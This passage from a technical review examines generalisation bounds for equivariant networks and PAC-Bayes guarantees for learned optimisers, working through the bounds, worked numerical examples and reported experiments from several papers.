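where C is a constant. The bound holds for any data distribution, symmetric or not. The first term falls very slowly as the sample grows. With d = 100, a hundred times more data lowers it by less than 5%.

Sannai and colleagues argue that the size of the group more than makes up for this. For 9,843 point clouds of 100 points each, they give the first term as about 10⁻¹⁵⁶, although their formula gives about 10⁻⁷⁹ if C is 1. Both numbers are negligible compared with the second term, which is 0.025 for δ = 0.05 regardless of the group.

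The paper's proof sketch also appears to support a much smaller saving. Minimising the sum of two terms in its last step gives a first term of order (1/(|G|n))^(1/d). With 100 points, the group then reduces this term by a factor of about 38.

For equivariant networks, |G| in the formula is replaced by the number of transformations that leave the first coordinate in place. This number is (d − 1)! if G contains all orderings of the d coordinates, but only 1 if G contains just the four cyclic shifts of a list of four values. The theorem therefore shows no gain for those shifts. The bound based on irreps does show a gain, because it depends on the number of free parameters.

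### Approximate symmetry

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, also count orbits, but they allow a transformation to change the loss by up to ε. Let λ be the fraction of the group's transformations that stay within this limit, and n the number of training examples. Their bound on the generalisation gap contains 2ε and a term that shrinks as λn grows, so doubling λ reduces that term as much as doubling n.

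They then bound the cost of the restriction. Some class of models with this much symmetry has an approximation error of at most

(Cλ^(1/r) − ε)²

or zero if the bracket is negative. Here r is the dimension of the group, and C grows with how quickly the target can change. Adding the two bounds gives a best value of λ. With r = 1, ε = 0 and the constants from Petrache and Trivedi's own illustration, it is about 33% for 10,000 examples and 13% for a million. As in the linear model, more data favour less symmetry.

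Petrache and Trivedi conclude that the best model is one whose symmetry matches that of the data. Their final formula doesn't quite support this, because C depends on how quickly the target varies but not on whether it is symmetric, so the formula includes an approximation error even when the symmetry holds exactly. An intermediate result in the paper avoids this problem by comparing the target's values within each orbit. The approximation error term is also only an upper bound, and they only conjecture a matching lower bound. The best λ therefore minimises an upper bound on the error, whereas the threshold of Mohammad and colleagues comes from comparing actual errors.

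### Separating equivariance from weight sharing and locality

A convolutional layer is equivariant, but it also shares weights and usually has local filters, which look at only a few inputs at a time. In Behboodi and Cesa's analysis of networks with one hidden layer, equivariance by itself adds nothing to the benefit of weight sharing, since some non-equivariant sharing patterns do equally well. Equivariance gives a further advantage only if the task has the symmetry, because the network can then fit the data while remaining equivariant.

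Local filters reduce the complexity term further, multiplying it by √(O/|G|), where O is the largest number of filter positions that use the same input value. For a filter of three values on a ring of 16, this factor is √(3/16), or about 0.43.

This saving is limited if the filters use only a few frequencies. By the uncertainty principle, a filter made from B frequencies has at least |G|/B non-zero values, so the factor is at least 1/√B. With four frequencies on the same ring, a filter has at least four non-zero values, and the factor is at least one half.

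In Behboodi and Cesa's experiments on CIFAR-10 images, networks whose filters were restricted to low frequencies had smaller generalisation gaps but lower test accuracy, because they fitted the data less well. Networks whose filters included higher frequencies benefited most from extra data.

### Orientations that are missing from the training data

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proposes training a classifier to tell the original data from randomly transformed copies, as a test of the common assumption that an input and its transformed copies are equally likely. If the classifier succeeds, some orientations are more common in the data than others. The test does not check whether the labels are symmetric.

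A built-in symmetry can be more useful when the data are uneven. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports an experiment in which small networks were trained on a narrow range of orientations and tested on others. With an exact symmetry and 512 examples, the equivariant network had an error of 0.438, compared with 2.252 for an ordinary network with seven times as many parameters. The equivariant network did better in 24 or 25 of the 25 combinations of sample size and degree of symmetry breaking, but the differences were within the noise where the symmetry was most broken.

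There was no clear crossover like the one Mohammad and colleagues found, probably because extra examples from the same narrow range give an ordinary network little information about other orientations. A PAC-Bayes bound for an ordinary network does not cover those orientations either, since it applies only to new data from the training distribution. If the symmetry is exact, an equivariant network's loss does not depend on orientation, so its bound covers all orientations.

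*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that an equivariant model kept 88–97% of its relative advantage when up to 30% of training labels were corrupted. This is evidence of robustness to noisy labels, but not to a wrongly assumed symmetry, because the task remained symmetric.

Larger models may benefit less from having a symmetry built in. Wilson cites the finding that some trained vision transformers are more translation equivariant than convolutional networks, which suggests that a network can learn a symmetry from enough data. By Elesedy and Zaidi's identity, the closer a trained predictor already is to satisfying the symmetry, the less it gains from having it enforced.

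## How is a PAC-Bayes guarantee derived for a learned optimiser?

Classical optimisation theory sets an algorithm's step sizes for the hardest problem in a class. Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, set them for average performance across problems. They fit the step sizes to a sample of problems and use PAC-Bayes to bound the average loss on new ones.

### From predictions to optimisation runs

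| Ordinary learning | Learned optimiser |
|---|---|
| Predictor h | A setting h of the algorithm's parameters |
| Data point | A problem instance |
| Loss | The objective's value after a fixed number of steps |
| True risk R(h) | The expected final value on a new problem |
| Empirical risk r(h) | The average final value on n training problems |

The running example is the heavy-ball method, which minimises a function ℓ by repeating the step

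xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − τ∇ℓ(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction of steepest increase, so the term with the step size τ moves downhill. The momentum term adds a fraction β of the previous step, much as a heavy ball keeps rolling. When β = 0, the update is ordinary gradient descent.

Here h is the pair (τ, β), and the prior and posterior are distributions over such pairs. If the starting point and the number of steps are fixed, h and the problem determine the final value of ℓ. The theory requires ℓ to be non-negative, but any function with a lower bound can be made non-negative by adding a constant.

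### Why a bounded-loss theorem does not apply

The bounds for classifiers assume a loss between 0 and 1, but a diverging optimiser can produce an arbitrarily large one. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) illustrates this with the functions ½cx², where c is 1 for 99% of problems and 100 for the rest. Each step of gradient descent with step size τ multiplies x by 1 − τc.

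With τ = 0.01, the step size suggested by worst-case theory, gradient descent solves the rare problems in one step but on the common ones moves x only 1% closer to the minimum per step. With τ = 1, it solves the common problems in one step but multiplies x by −99 at every step on the rare ones. Starting from x = 1, the average loss after 50 steps is 0.18 for τ = 0.01 and about 10¹⁹⁹ for τ = 1.

A sample of 100 problems has a 37% chance of containing no rare ones. The empirical risk of τ = 1 is then zero, so the training losses alone cannot give a useful bound on the true risk.

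### A one-sided inequality for non-negative losses

An upper bound on the true risk fails only if the sample makes the algorithm look better than it is. This is easier to control than the opposite error. A single huge loss can pull the sample average far above its mean, but no single loss can pull it far below, because losses are never negative. For a non-negative random variable X with a finite mean square, and any λ > 0,

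E[ exp(−λ(X − E[X])) ] ≤ exp( λ² E[X²] / 2 )

The proof uses the fact that exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for u ≥ 0. Setting u = λX and averaging gives

E[exp(−λX)] ≤ 1 − λE[X] + λ²E[X²]/2 ≤ exp( −λE[X] + λ²E[X²]/2 )

and multiplying both sides by exp(λE[X]) completes it. For n independent problems, replacing λ with λ/n and multiplying the inequalities together gives

E_S[ exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ² E[X²] / (2n) )

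where X is now the final loss of setting h on a random problem. This limits the exponential moment, which is the only part of the PAC-Bayes proof that needs a bounded loss. The change of measure and Markov's inequality then work as before.

The remaining step is to bound E[X²]. Sucker and Ochs first assume that, for each h, the final loss never exceeds a known multiple of the initial loss. This gives the bound, but the assumption must hold for essentially every problem, so it excludes settings such as τ = 1 in the example above. They found it too restrictive to allow much improvement over the standard step sizes.

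### Counting only the runs that converge

The derivation leaves out the runs that diverge and tracks how common they are. Here, a run "converges" if its final loss is below its initial loss, a much weaker condition than approaching a minimum. Let p(h) be the probability that setting h converges on a new problem. The convergence risk R_c(h) is the expected final loss given that the run converges. Its empirical version r_c(h) is the sum of the final losses of the converged training runs, divided by n · p(h).

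In the example, τ = 1 has a convergence probability of 99% and a convergence risk of zero, while τ = 0.01 has a probability of 100% and a risk of 0.18.

The final loss of a converged run is below its initial loss, ℓ₀, so its mean square is easy to limit. The resulting theorem requires independent problems, a finite E[ℓ₀²] and a prior that gives no weight to settings with p(h) = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q and all M values of λ on a list fixed in advance,

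R_c(Q) ≤ r_c(Q) + [ KL(Q||P) + ln(M/δ) ] / λ + (λ / 2n) · E[ℓ₀²] · E_Q[ 1/p(h)² ]

Unlike the margins for classifiers, this margin depends on the scale of the loss. Even with the best λ and zero divergence, the last two terms add up to at least √(2 ln(M/δ)/n) times the root mean square of the initial loss. Sucker and Ochs use δ = 0.01 and M = 25,000 values of λ, so this minimum is 54% of the root-mean-square initial loss for n = 100 training problems and 17% for n = 1,000.

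The right-hand side also contains p(h) and E[ℓ₀²], which depend on the unknown distribution of problems. In practice they have to be estimated, and the theorem does not account for estimation error. Replacing p(h) with a cautious lower limit would keep the bound valid, because a smaller p(h) only increases the right-hand side. E[ℓ₀²] would need a known upper limit.

### Learning as a search over one number

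For a fixed λ, the change-of-measure inequality gives the best posterior exactly. It weights each setting in proportion to

P(h) · exp( −λ r_c(h) − λ² E[ℓ₀²] / (2n p(h)²) )

This is a Gibbs posterior with an extra penalty for settings that often diverge. As λ varies, these posteriors form an exponential family relative to the prior. That is, the logarithm of each posterior's density relative to the prior is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of two fixed functions of h, r_c(h) and 1/p(h)², and λ determines the weights.

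Substituting the best posterior into the bound leaves a function of λ alone:

B(λ) = (1/λ) · [ ln(M/δ) − ln E_P exp( −λ r_c(h) − λ² E[ℓ₀²] / (2n p(h)²) ) ]

Learning then means finding the λ that minimises B(λ). Sucker and Ochs draw between 50 and 500 settings from the prior and run each on the training problems. They can then evaluate B at all 25,000 values of λ without running the optimiser again. The resulting posterior is a list of weights on the sampled settings.

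### Why the prior must already exclude divergence

Minimising the bound does not guarantee a high convergence probability. A setting might converge very quickly but on only a few problems, and the penalty for its small p(h) may not outweigh its low convergence risk.

The user therefore specifies a minimum convergence probability, such as 90%, and the prior gives zero probability to every setting with p(h) below it. Every posterior with a finite divergence from the prior also gives those settings zero probability, so learning from the training problems can only change the weights of the remaining settings. Sucker and Ochs call the proof trivial but stress that learning preserves any property of this kind that the prior has.

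As with other data-dependent priors, the problems used to build this one must be separate from those in the bound. For the heavy-ball method, the procedure starts with a uniform distribution around the standard worst-case values. The momentum ranges from half to twice its standard value, and the range of step sizes moves upwards when the user accepts a lower convergence probability. The program then

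- draws settings and runs the learning procedure on half of the prior's problems
- estimates each setting's convergence probability on the other half
- keeps the settings that reach the required probability or, if there are many, only those with the highest posterior density
- spreads a new uniform distribution between the smallest and largest values kept, and usually repeats the process once.

The requirement therefore depends on estimates. If the check uses 50 problems, a setting that converges on 85% of problems has about a 22% chance of passing a 90% threshold. The last step can also introduce untested combinations, such as the largest retained step size with the smallest retained momentum. This combination is the most likely to diverge, because the heavy-ball method is stable on a quadratic function only if τL < 2(1 + β), where L is the function's largest curvature.

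### Experiments with two parameters

Sucker and Ochs tested the method on quadratic functions ½‖Ax − b‖² of 50 variables. They report results for the single most probable setting under the posterior, although the theorem covers the average over the posterior.

One experiment used 200 problems with the same matrix A to learn the step size of gradient descent, applying the version of the theorem that requires guaranteed convergence. As the number of steps rose from 5 to 135, the posterior concentrated near 2/(L + μ), where μ is the smallest curvature, which is the best step size in the worst case. This makes sense because, after many steps, most of the remaining error lies in the directions where it shrinks most slowly.

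The heavy-ball experiments used problems with different curvatures. In the appendix's set-up, L is drawn uniformly between 1 and 5,000 and μ is 0.05. The standard values for this set-up are a step size of about 0.0008 and a momentum of 0.987. Sucker and Ochs used 100 problems to build the prior, 100 for training and 200 for testing, and ran 50 steps on each.

With a required convergence probability of 90%, the learned setting had a much lower test loss than the standard one. Lowering the requirement to 70%, 50% or 30% brought no further gain, apparently because the procedure made little use of the freedom to diverge. In tests on 25 further sets of 250 problems, the proportion of runs that converged was always well above the required minimum. Sucker and Ochs attribute this to the way they built the prior.

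They credit the improvement to excluding the worst case, but a rough calculation suggests that much of it could come from tuning the algorithm to 50 steps. Excluding the hardest 10% of problems only lowers the largest L from 5,000 to 4,500. The standard step size and momentum are designed for long runs, and after 50 steps the error still oscillates at 73% or more of its initial size. A step size of 0.0007 with a momentum of 0.8 also converges on every problem in the range, and in 50 steps it removes at least 97% of the error in every direction with a curvature above about 16.

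To test the bound, Sucker and Ochs used 200 problems for the prior, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They needed this many training problems because the bound was loose for small training sets. The learned setting clearly outperformed the standard one. They describe the bound as a good estimate of the mean loss, though not perfectly tight, and plot it without giving its value.

### Learning the whole update rule

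Sucker and colleagues extend the method from two parameters to small neural networks that compute each step. For quadratic functions, one network combines the gradient, the previous move and their product into a direction, treating every coordinate the same way. Another network chooses the step size from the lengths of these vectors and the two latest loss values.

The theorem changes in one respect. A run now counts as successful if its final loss is below a threshold, which can differ between problems and need not be the initial loss. If the threshold is a constant s, every setting succeeds with probability at least p_min, and the best λ is among the candidates, the bound becomes

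risk of successful runs ≤ empirical risk of successful runs + (s / p_min) · √( 2[KL(Q||P) + ln(M/δ)] / n )

A lower threshold reduces the margin, but fewer settings can reach it reliably enough.

Most of the effort goes into building the prior. The program first trains the networks to imitate a standard algorithm such as gradient descent, so that they do not diverge immediately. It then trains them to reduce the ratio of each loss to the one before. Minimising the sum of the losses instead would let the large early values dominate, and the algorithm would learn to start fast and then slow down. Randomly varying the length of the training runs helps the algorithm keep working beyond their average length.

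A random search starts from the trained weights and collects 100 versions of the algorithm, rejecting any whose estimated success probability is below 95%. A version that always succeeds needs to solve about 58 problems before the program accepts the estimate. The prior assigns a probability to each of these 100 versions, and the posterior changes only those probabilities.

This is why the bound can be informative for a neural network even with so few problems. If the 100 versions had equal prior probability, the divergence could not exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6, however many weights each network had. But almost all the learning happens before the PAC-Bayes step, on the problems set aside for the prior. The training problems then serve mainly as a held-out test of already trained algorithms, as they do for classifiers with well-trained priors.

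### Results on five classes of problem

Sucker and colleagues used 250 problems each for building the prior, checking the success probability, computing the bound and testing. They ran four main experiments and a further one on MNIST, where they used less data because each step took a lot of computation. The comparison algorithms are standard for each type of problem. The experiments use the same number of steps as the bound.

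| Problem | Variables | Steps | Comparison | Measured result | Predicted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic functions | 200 | 350 | Heavy-ball | Lower loss by orders of magnitude | Not tight, but below heavy-ball's loss |
| Sharpening noisy images | 46,750 | 50 | Nesterov's accelerated gradient | Close to the reference loss after 5 steps | Not tight, but below Nesterov's loss |
| Lasso (regression favouring sparse solutions) | 350 | 350 | FISTA | 100 steps match 5,000 of FISTA | Not tight, but below FISTA's loss |
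| Training a small network on noisy curves | 351 | 100 | Adam, best of 100 step sizes | Reached the noise level in about 25 steps; Adam did not in 200 | Roughly equal to Adam's loss |
| Training an MNIST classifier | 13,090 | – | Adam | All images correct after about 50 steps; Adam needed about 200 | Not tight |

The learned algorithms were also faster in computing time, but on the image and Lasso problems they often could not reach very high accuracy.

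The paper plots the bounds without giving their values, but its settings show why they are loose. With 250 problems, δ = 0.05 and 75,000 candidate values of λ, the margin is at least 34% of the root-mean-square threshold over successful runs. Using 100 well-spaced values of λ instead would avoid part of this, reducing the minimum to about 25%. Testing a single algorithm, with both the algorithm and λ fixed in advance, would reduce it to about 15%.

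The bounds cover only successful runs, and the design allows up to 5% of runs to fail, so they support a narrower claim than Sucker and colleagues' conclusion that the learned algorithms provably outperform the standard ones. On the quadratic functions, a few unstable test runs raised the mean loss far above the median. The bound also applies only to a fixed number of steps, so it does not show that the algorithm would eventually converge. As in the earlier paper, the test results are for the single most probable version, while the plotted bound is for the whole posterior. Because the prior is a finite list, the theorem could cover the most probable version directly, with a divergence of ln(1/P(h)).

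The method also needs a lot of computation. Evaluating 100 versions on the 500 problems used for the prior and the bound takes 50,000 optimisation runs, besides the original training.

### Keeping the loss bounded by design

If an algorithm's design limits its loss for every setting of its parameters, no runs need to be left out. *Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) restricts the learned updates so that the algorithm always converges. Its loss then has an upper limit over any bounded set of problems and starting points, so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies.

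*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues, 2026) achieves a similar effect by clipping. Its algorithm splits the variables into two blocks and alternately updates each with the other fixed. Neural networks replace the slow solvers normally used for these updates, and the last layer of each network clips its output to a fixed range, so the iterates stay bounded whatever the weights are. Each iteration has its own pair of networks. The prior treats their weights as a random walk from one iteration to the next, so the complexity term depends on how much the weights change between iterations. On matrix completion and CT image reconstruction, the learned method was 5 to 13 times faster than a standard one at the same accuracy.

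Another option is to cap the loss itself. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) examines a loss equal to the final distance from the solution divided by the initial distance, capped at 1. This satisfies the theorem but hides differences between small errors. With 1,000 training problems, a divergence of zero and δ = 0.05, the Seeger-Maurer bound cannot fall below about 0.7%, even if the algorithm reduces the distance a millionfold. In tests on Lasso problems, the bound for this loss was worse than the measured performance of optimisers with no learning. A loss that accounts for the scale of the errors gave a much more informative bound.

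Some later work applies the bound to other measures of performance. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, train learned optimisers by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, and can use a loss that depends only on whether a run succeeded. Ochs and Sucker (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms*, extend the theory to bounded measures of a whole run, such as the number of steps to reach a solution.

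## What does such a guarantee promise when the optimiser meets new problems?

People who use an optimiser often want to know how often it will fail, rather than its average final loss. A quadcopter's controller, for example, may have to solve a new optimisation problem every twentieth of a second, and a late solution is useless. Sambharya and Stellato therefore bound the failure rate for both classical and learned optimisers.

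### From a loss to a failure rate

The user picks a number of steps k, a measure of error and a tolerance. A run fails if its error after k steps is at or above the tolerance. The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the true risk is the failure rate on new problems. A run that diverges counts as one failure, however large its final error. The bounds for losses between 0 and 1 therefore apply without any assumption about convergence.

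A classical algorithm with standard settings does not depend on the sample. If it fails on a proportion r of n sample problems, its failure rate R on new problems satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(r||R) ≤ ln(2/δ) / n

For a learned optimiser that draws its weights from a posterior Q, Sambharya and Stellato use an older form of the Seeger-Maurer bound, with ln(n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ).

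### The price of learning

Suppose an optimiser solves all 1,000 problems in a sample, and δ = 0.05. A fixed algorithm with failure rate p does this with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any p above 0.3%, so we can certify a failure rate of at most 0.3%. The general formula above is slightly looser and gives 0.37%.

For a learned optimiser with a divergence of 20, the right-hand side of the Seeger-Maurer bound is (20 + 7.1)/1,000, or 0.0271. This gives a limit of 1 − exp(−0.0271), or 2.7%. The older form of the bound gives 2.9%. The learned optimiser's limit is about nine times the other optimiser's, although both solved every problem in the sample.

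The table gives the limits for two sample sizes, from the exact calculation for the fixed algorithm and from the Seeger-Maurer bound for the learned ones.

| Optimiser, with no failures in the sample | 1,000 problems | 50,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.30% | 0.006% |
| Learned, KL = 0 | 0.71% | 0.018% |
| Learned, KL = 20 | 2.7% | 0.058% |
| Learned, KL = 500 | 39.8% | 1.0% |

Learning an optimiser is still worthwhile if the fixed algorithm fails much more often than the learned one. As with classifiers, testing on problems not used in training avoids the looser bound. If the trained optimiser solves 1,000 such problems without a failure, the 0.3% limit applies to its failure rate.

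### Fixed algorithms compared with worst-case theory

Sambharya and Stellato tested classical solvers on three tasks: sharpening blurred images of letters, tracking a vehicle from noisy position readings (robust Kalman filtering), and controlling a quadcopter. They measured error by the fixed-point residual, the distance the next step would move the current point. The table shows how many steps the solvers took to bring this residual below 0.01 on a given share of problems. Each guarantee uses 1,000 sample problems and holds with probability 99.2%.

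| Task | Share of problems | Measured steps | Guaranteed steps | Worst-case theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image sharpening | 90% | 285 | 362 | 80,932 |
| Image sharpening | 99% | 320 | 508 | 80,932 |
| Vehicle tracking | 90% | 144 | 154 | 64 million |
| Vehicle tracking | 99% | 150 | 162 | 64 million |
| Quadcopter control | 90% | 1,367 | 1,509 | 83 million |
| Quadcopter control | 99% | 1,504 | 1,995 | 83 million |

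For tracking and quadcopter control, the best available theory only shows that the residual after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so guaranteeing a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The worst-case figures are estimates, because they depend on the distance from the starting point to the solution, which Sambharya and Stellato took to be 1.1 times the largest distance they had observed. The two guarantees also differ in kind, since worst-case theory covers every problem and the sampled guarantee allows 1% or 10% of problems to fail.

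The sample size limits the success rate that anyone can certify. Sambharya and Stellato set δ to 0.0001 for each tolerance. If no run fails, the certified success rate is then 37% with 10 problems, 90.6% with 100 and 99.0% with 1,000. Running the solver for longer may turn failures into successes, but it gives no independent evidence about other problems. For classical algorithms, one can use the better of this guarantee and the worst-case guarantee, which ensures that no run fails after enough steps.

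### Training an optimiser to minimise its bound

Sambharya and Stellato adapt Dziugaite and Roy's search for a posterior with a low bound from image classifiers to optimisers run on training problems. Their prior has a separate variance for each group of weights, such as step sizes or matrices, because these can differ greatly in scale. During training, they replace the 0-1 failure with a smooth function of the loss. The printed formula, 1/(1 + exp(loss)), falls as the loss rises, so it is presumably missing a minus sign.

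Sambharya and Stellato differentiate the kl form of the bound directly, which is tighter than the McAllester form that Dziugaite and Roy's search minimised. If q is the empirical risk, c the right-hand side of the kl bound and p the resulting limit on the true risk, the derivative of p with respect to c is p(1 − p)/(p − q), with q held fixed. A program can therefore find p by bisection and still calculate the gradient.

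Minimising the bound alone often pulled the weights so close to the prior that the optimiser learned little. The training objective therefore included a penalty to keep the bound's right-hand side near a target, with six targets tried between 0.01 and 0.3. With 50,000 training problems, a target of 0.01 allows KL(Q||P) and the logarithmic terms to total 500.

The posterior's training failure rate has to be estimated from random draws, as with Dziugaite and Roy's networks, so the final guarantee combines two bounds. The program draws up to 20,000 weight settings and runs each on every training problem, which can take a billion short runs. The fixed-algorithm inequality, with the number of draws as n, converts the observed failure rate into a limit on the posterior's training failure rate. The PAC-Bayes bound then converts that limit into one for new problems. If none of the runs fail, the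 first limit is about 0.06% and the second about 1.2%, for a target of 0.01. The procedure can be repeated with the same trained weights for a different tolerance, number of steps or measure of error.

### Guaranteed and measured results

The main test was sparse coding, the recovery of a signal with mostly zero entries from noisy measurements. Each signal had 512 entries, about 51 of them non-zero, and was recovered from 256 measurements. ISTA, a classical method, alternates gradient steps with a step that shrinks entries towards zero, and FISTA is its accelerated version. The other four methods learn some or all of ISTA's components. For each method, the table gives an error level that at least 90% of problems were at or below after 10 steps. The error is the squared error as a percentage of the signal's squared size.

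| Method | Learned weights | Measured error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | 0 | 98% | – |
| FISTA | 0 | 69% | – |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | 74% | 100% |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| ALISTA | 20 | 0.11% | 0.32% |
| GLISTA | 50 | 0.008% | 0.013% |

LISTA learns two full matrices for every step. Sambharya and Stellato think it does poorly because having so many weights makes the divergence large and hard to reduce. ALISTA learns only a step size and a threshold for each step. TiLISTA learns one matrix, which still means many weights, but they don't make the bound poor because the prior is centred on a good matrix computed without any training signals.

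In another experiment, a small neural network learned to choose the starting point for gradient descent on quadratic functions of 20 variables. To bring the residual below 0.001 on 90% of problems, gradient descent needed 533 steps from zero and 184 from the learned starting points. The guarantee for the learned starting points was 249 steps. The descent steps are unchanged, so worst-case theory still applies after enough steps.

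The last experiment used model-agnostic meta-learning, which learns initial weights from which a network can adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. Each task was to fit a sine curve to five points. After ten steps, the guaranteed squared error for 90% of tasks was 0.447. The measured value was 0.158, compared with 4.342 for a network pre-trained in the ordinary way. The experiment gave no guarantee covering 95% of tasks, because the bound on the failure rate never fell below 5%.

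### Guarantees about the whole run

A bound for step 50 does not show when a run first reached the tolerance, or how steadily it got there. Ochs and Sucker treat the entire sequence of iterates as the random outcome. Any bounded number calculated from that sequence can then serve as the loss. For a quantity between 0 and T, and a λ fixed in advance, they prove that

true average ≤ empirical average + [ KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ + λT² / (2n)

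One such quantity is the stopping time, the number of steps until the run meets a chosen criterion. It needs a cap. If the cap is 500 steps, a run that hasn't met the criterion by then counts as 500. For 1,000 problems, a divergence of zero and δ = 0.05, the best λ gives a margin of 39 steps. Hoeffding's lemma, the standard result for bounded variables, would replace the 2 in the last term with an 8 and halve this margin.

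A guarantee can also bound the contraction factor, the average factor by which each step multiplies the remaining error. A factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the error after 100 steps, while 0.95 leaves 0.6%. The bound must be fairly tight to be useful, because an upper limit of 1 or more does not guarantee any progress.

In the experiments, the stopping-time bounds were informative on all five classes of problem. On quadratic functions, the average stopping time was below 300 steps, with a cap of 500. The contraction bounds were vacuous for image restoration and for training a network on small batches of data. Average stopping times were often well above the median because a few hard problems took much longer, so a bound on the average is a poor guide to how long a typical run takes.

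### Convergence with high probability

Nobody can observe convergence directly, since it depends on infinitely many steps. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, instead look for observable conditions that imply it. They use an existing theorem for a broad class of functions, including many that are neither smooth nor convex. It guarantees convergence to a critical point, where the slope is zero in a generalised sense, if the iterates stay bounded and two conditions hold at every step for some positive constants a and b:

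- the loss falls by at least a times the squared length of the step
- the slope at the new point is at most b times the length of the step.

The second condition excludes runs that stall. Suppose a run on x²/2 starts at x = 3 and moves left by ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on. The loss falls at every step, but the run approaches x = 2, so the slope never drops below 2. Because the steps shrink towards zero, no value of b works.

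A PAC-Bayes bound then limits how often the conditions fail on new problems, and the algorithm converges on at least the remaining share of the problems. This guarantee covers the limit of the run, which a bound for a fixed number of steps cannot do. It also places no restrictions on the learned update. The bounds certified convergence on about 75% of quadratic problems and 92% of problems that involved training a small network. For the quadratics, the estimated share that converged was much higher, because a run can converge without meeting the conditions.

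In practice, the guarantee is weaker than the theorem. For the quadratics, Sucker and Ochs checked 500 steps, and they acknowledge that a finite check only approximates the result. Over finitely many steps, any run that keeps moving, including the stalling run above, satisfies the slope condition for some b. The definition also allows a to differ between runs, so the decrease condition requires only that the loss fall at each of those steps. The percentages therefore measure how often the loss keeps falling for 500 steps, and convergence beyond that is an extrapolation.

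The method is also poorly suited to stochastic optimisation, because noisy steps sometimes raise the loss. Sucker and Ochs add that it is difficult and slow to train an algorithm that meets the conditions on most problems.

### Which new problems the guarantee covers

All these bounds assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the sample, which can make the guarantee narrow. In the quadcopter experiment, successive control problems in one flight are not independent. Sambharya and Stellato pooled problems from many simulated flights and sampled from the pool at random, with replacement. This makes the draws independent, but the guarantee then applies to further draws from the pool, not to the sequence of problems in a new flight.

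Even within the distribution, one cannot tell from the guarantee which problems the optimiser will fail on. A failure rate of 2.7% could mean that it fails on every problem of one rare type. If that type later makes up half of the problems, the failure rate rises to at least 50%. If no kind of problem becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. To calculate such a limit, one has to know how far the distribution can change.

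### Equivariance as a design rule

Classical optimisers often work on problems very different from those they were designed for. Castera and Ochs (2024), in *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms*, attribute part of this to equivariance under transformations of the optimisation problem. For example, shifting a function and the starting point by the same amount shifts the path of gradient descent by that amount too. A learned optimiser that uses absolute positions may not have this property.

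Castera and Ochs build five such properties into a learned algorithm:

| Change to the problem | Required response | How the design achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| More or fewer variables | The algorithm still runs | The same small network processes every coordinate |
| Shift | The path shifts | The inputs use gradients and differences between iterates, not positions |
| Reordering of the variables | The path reorders | Coordinates interact only through an average |
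| Rescaling of the variables | The path rescales | The layers use ReLU and have no bias terms |
| Objective multiplied by a positive number | The path stays the same | The inputs do not depend on the objective's scale |

The design is not equivariant to rotations because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, is not rotation-equivariant either. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) applies equivariance to hand-designed optimisers for network weights.

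The algorithm modifies BFGS, a classical method that estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients. The output of a network with roughly 200 weights replaces one vector in the BFGS formula. Before training, this output equals the original vector, so learning starts from ordinary BFGS.

Castera and Ochs trained the network on 20 quadratic functions of 100 variables, with 40 steps each. It then outperformed BFGS on new quadratics, on functions of 500 variables and, for almost all problems, in runs of 100 steps. It also outperformed BFGS on five other kinds of problem, including logistic regression, where older learned optimisers were slow or oscillated. These comparisons do not separate the effect of equivariance from the effect of the BFGS formula around the network. The convergence theorem for the new algorithm assumes that the curvature estimates stay within fixed limits,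 which the network does not guarantee.

Castera and Ochs do not compute a PAC-Bayes bound, but exact equivariance would extend such a bound to shifted problems, as it extends a network's bound to unseen orientations. The starting point would have to shift with the problem, and for a rescaled objective the tolerance would have to be relative to the initial error. No equivariance argument applies to the change from quadratic functions to logistic regression, so the only evidence there is experimental.

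### Tests on larger problems and longer runs

Learned optimisers for neural networks are usually trained on small tasks and short runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, report that, as a result, these optimisers often cannot compete with hand-designed ones. The researchers shifted training effort to longer runs, where the learned optimisers fail, and used expert optimisers as a guide. This substantially improved results on long runs and unfamiliar tasks, including language models and ImageNet classifiers.

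Other recent optimisers have worked far outside their training conditions. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimiser trained on 160-step classification tasks. After 250,000 steps, it was still ahead of Adam on one small language model and level with it on another. It also matched Adam on a model about 10,000 times larger than any in its training, though Adam still updated the embeddings and the output layer. *Celo2* (2026) reports that its optimiser generalised to a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a million times larger than its training tasks, and to runs 25 times longer. These results do not support a bound on the failure rate because the tasks were selected, not sampled at random from a distribution.

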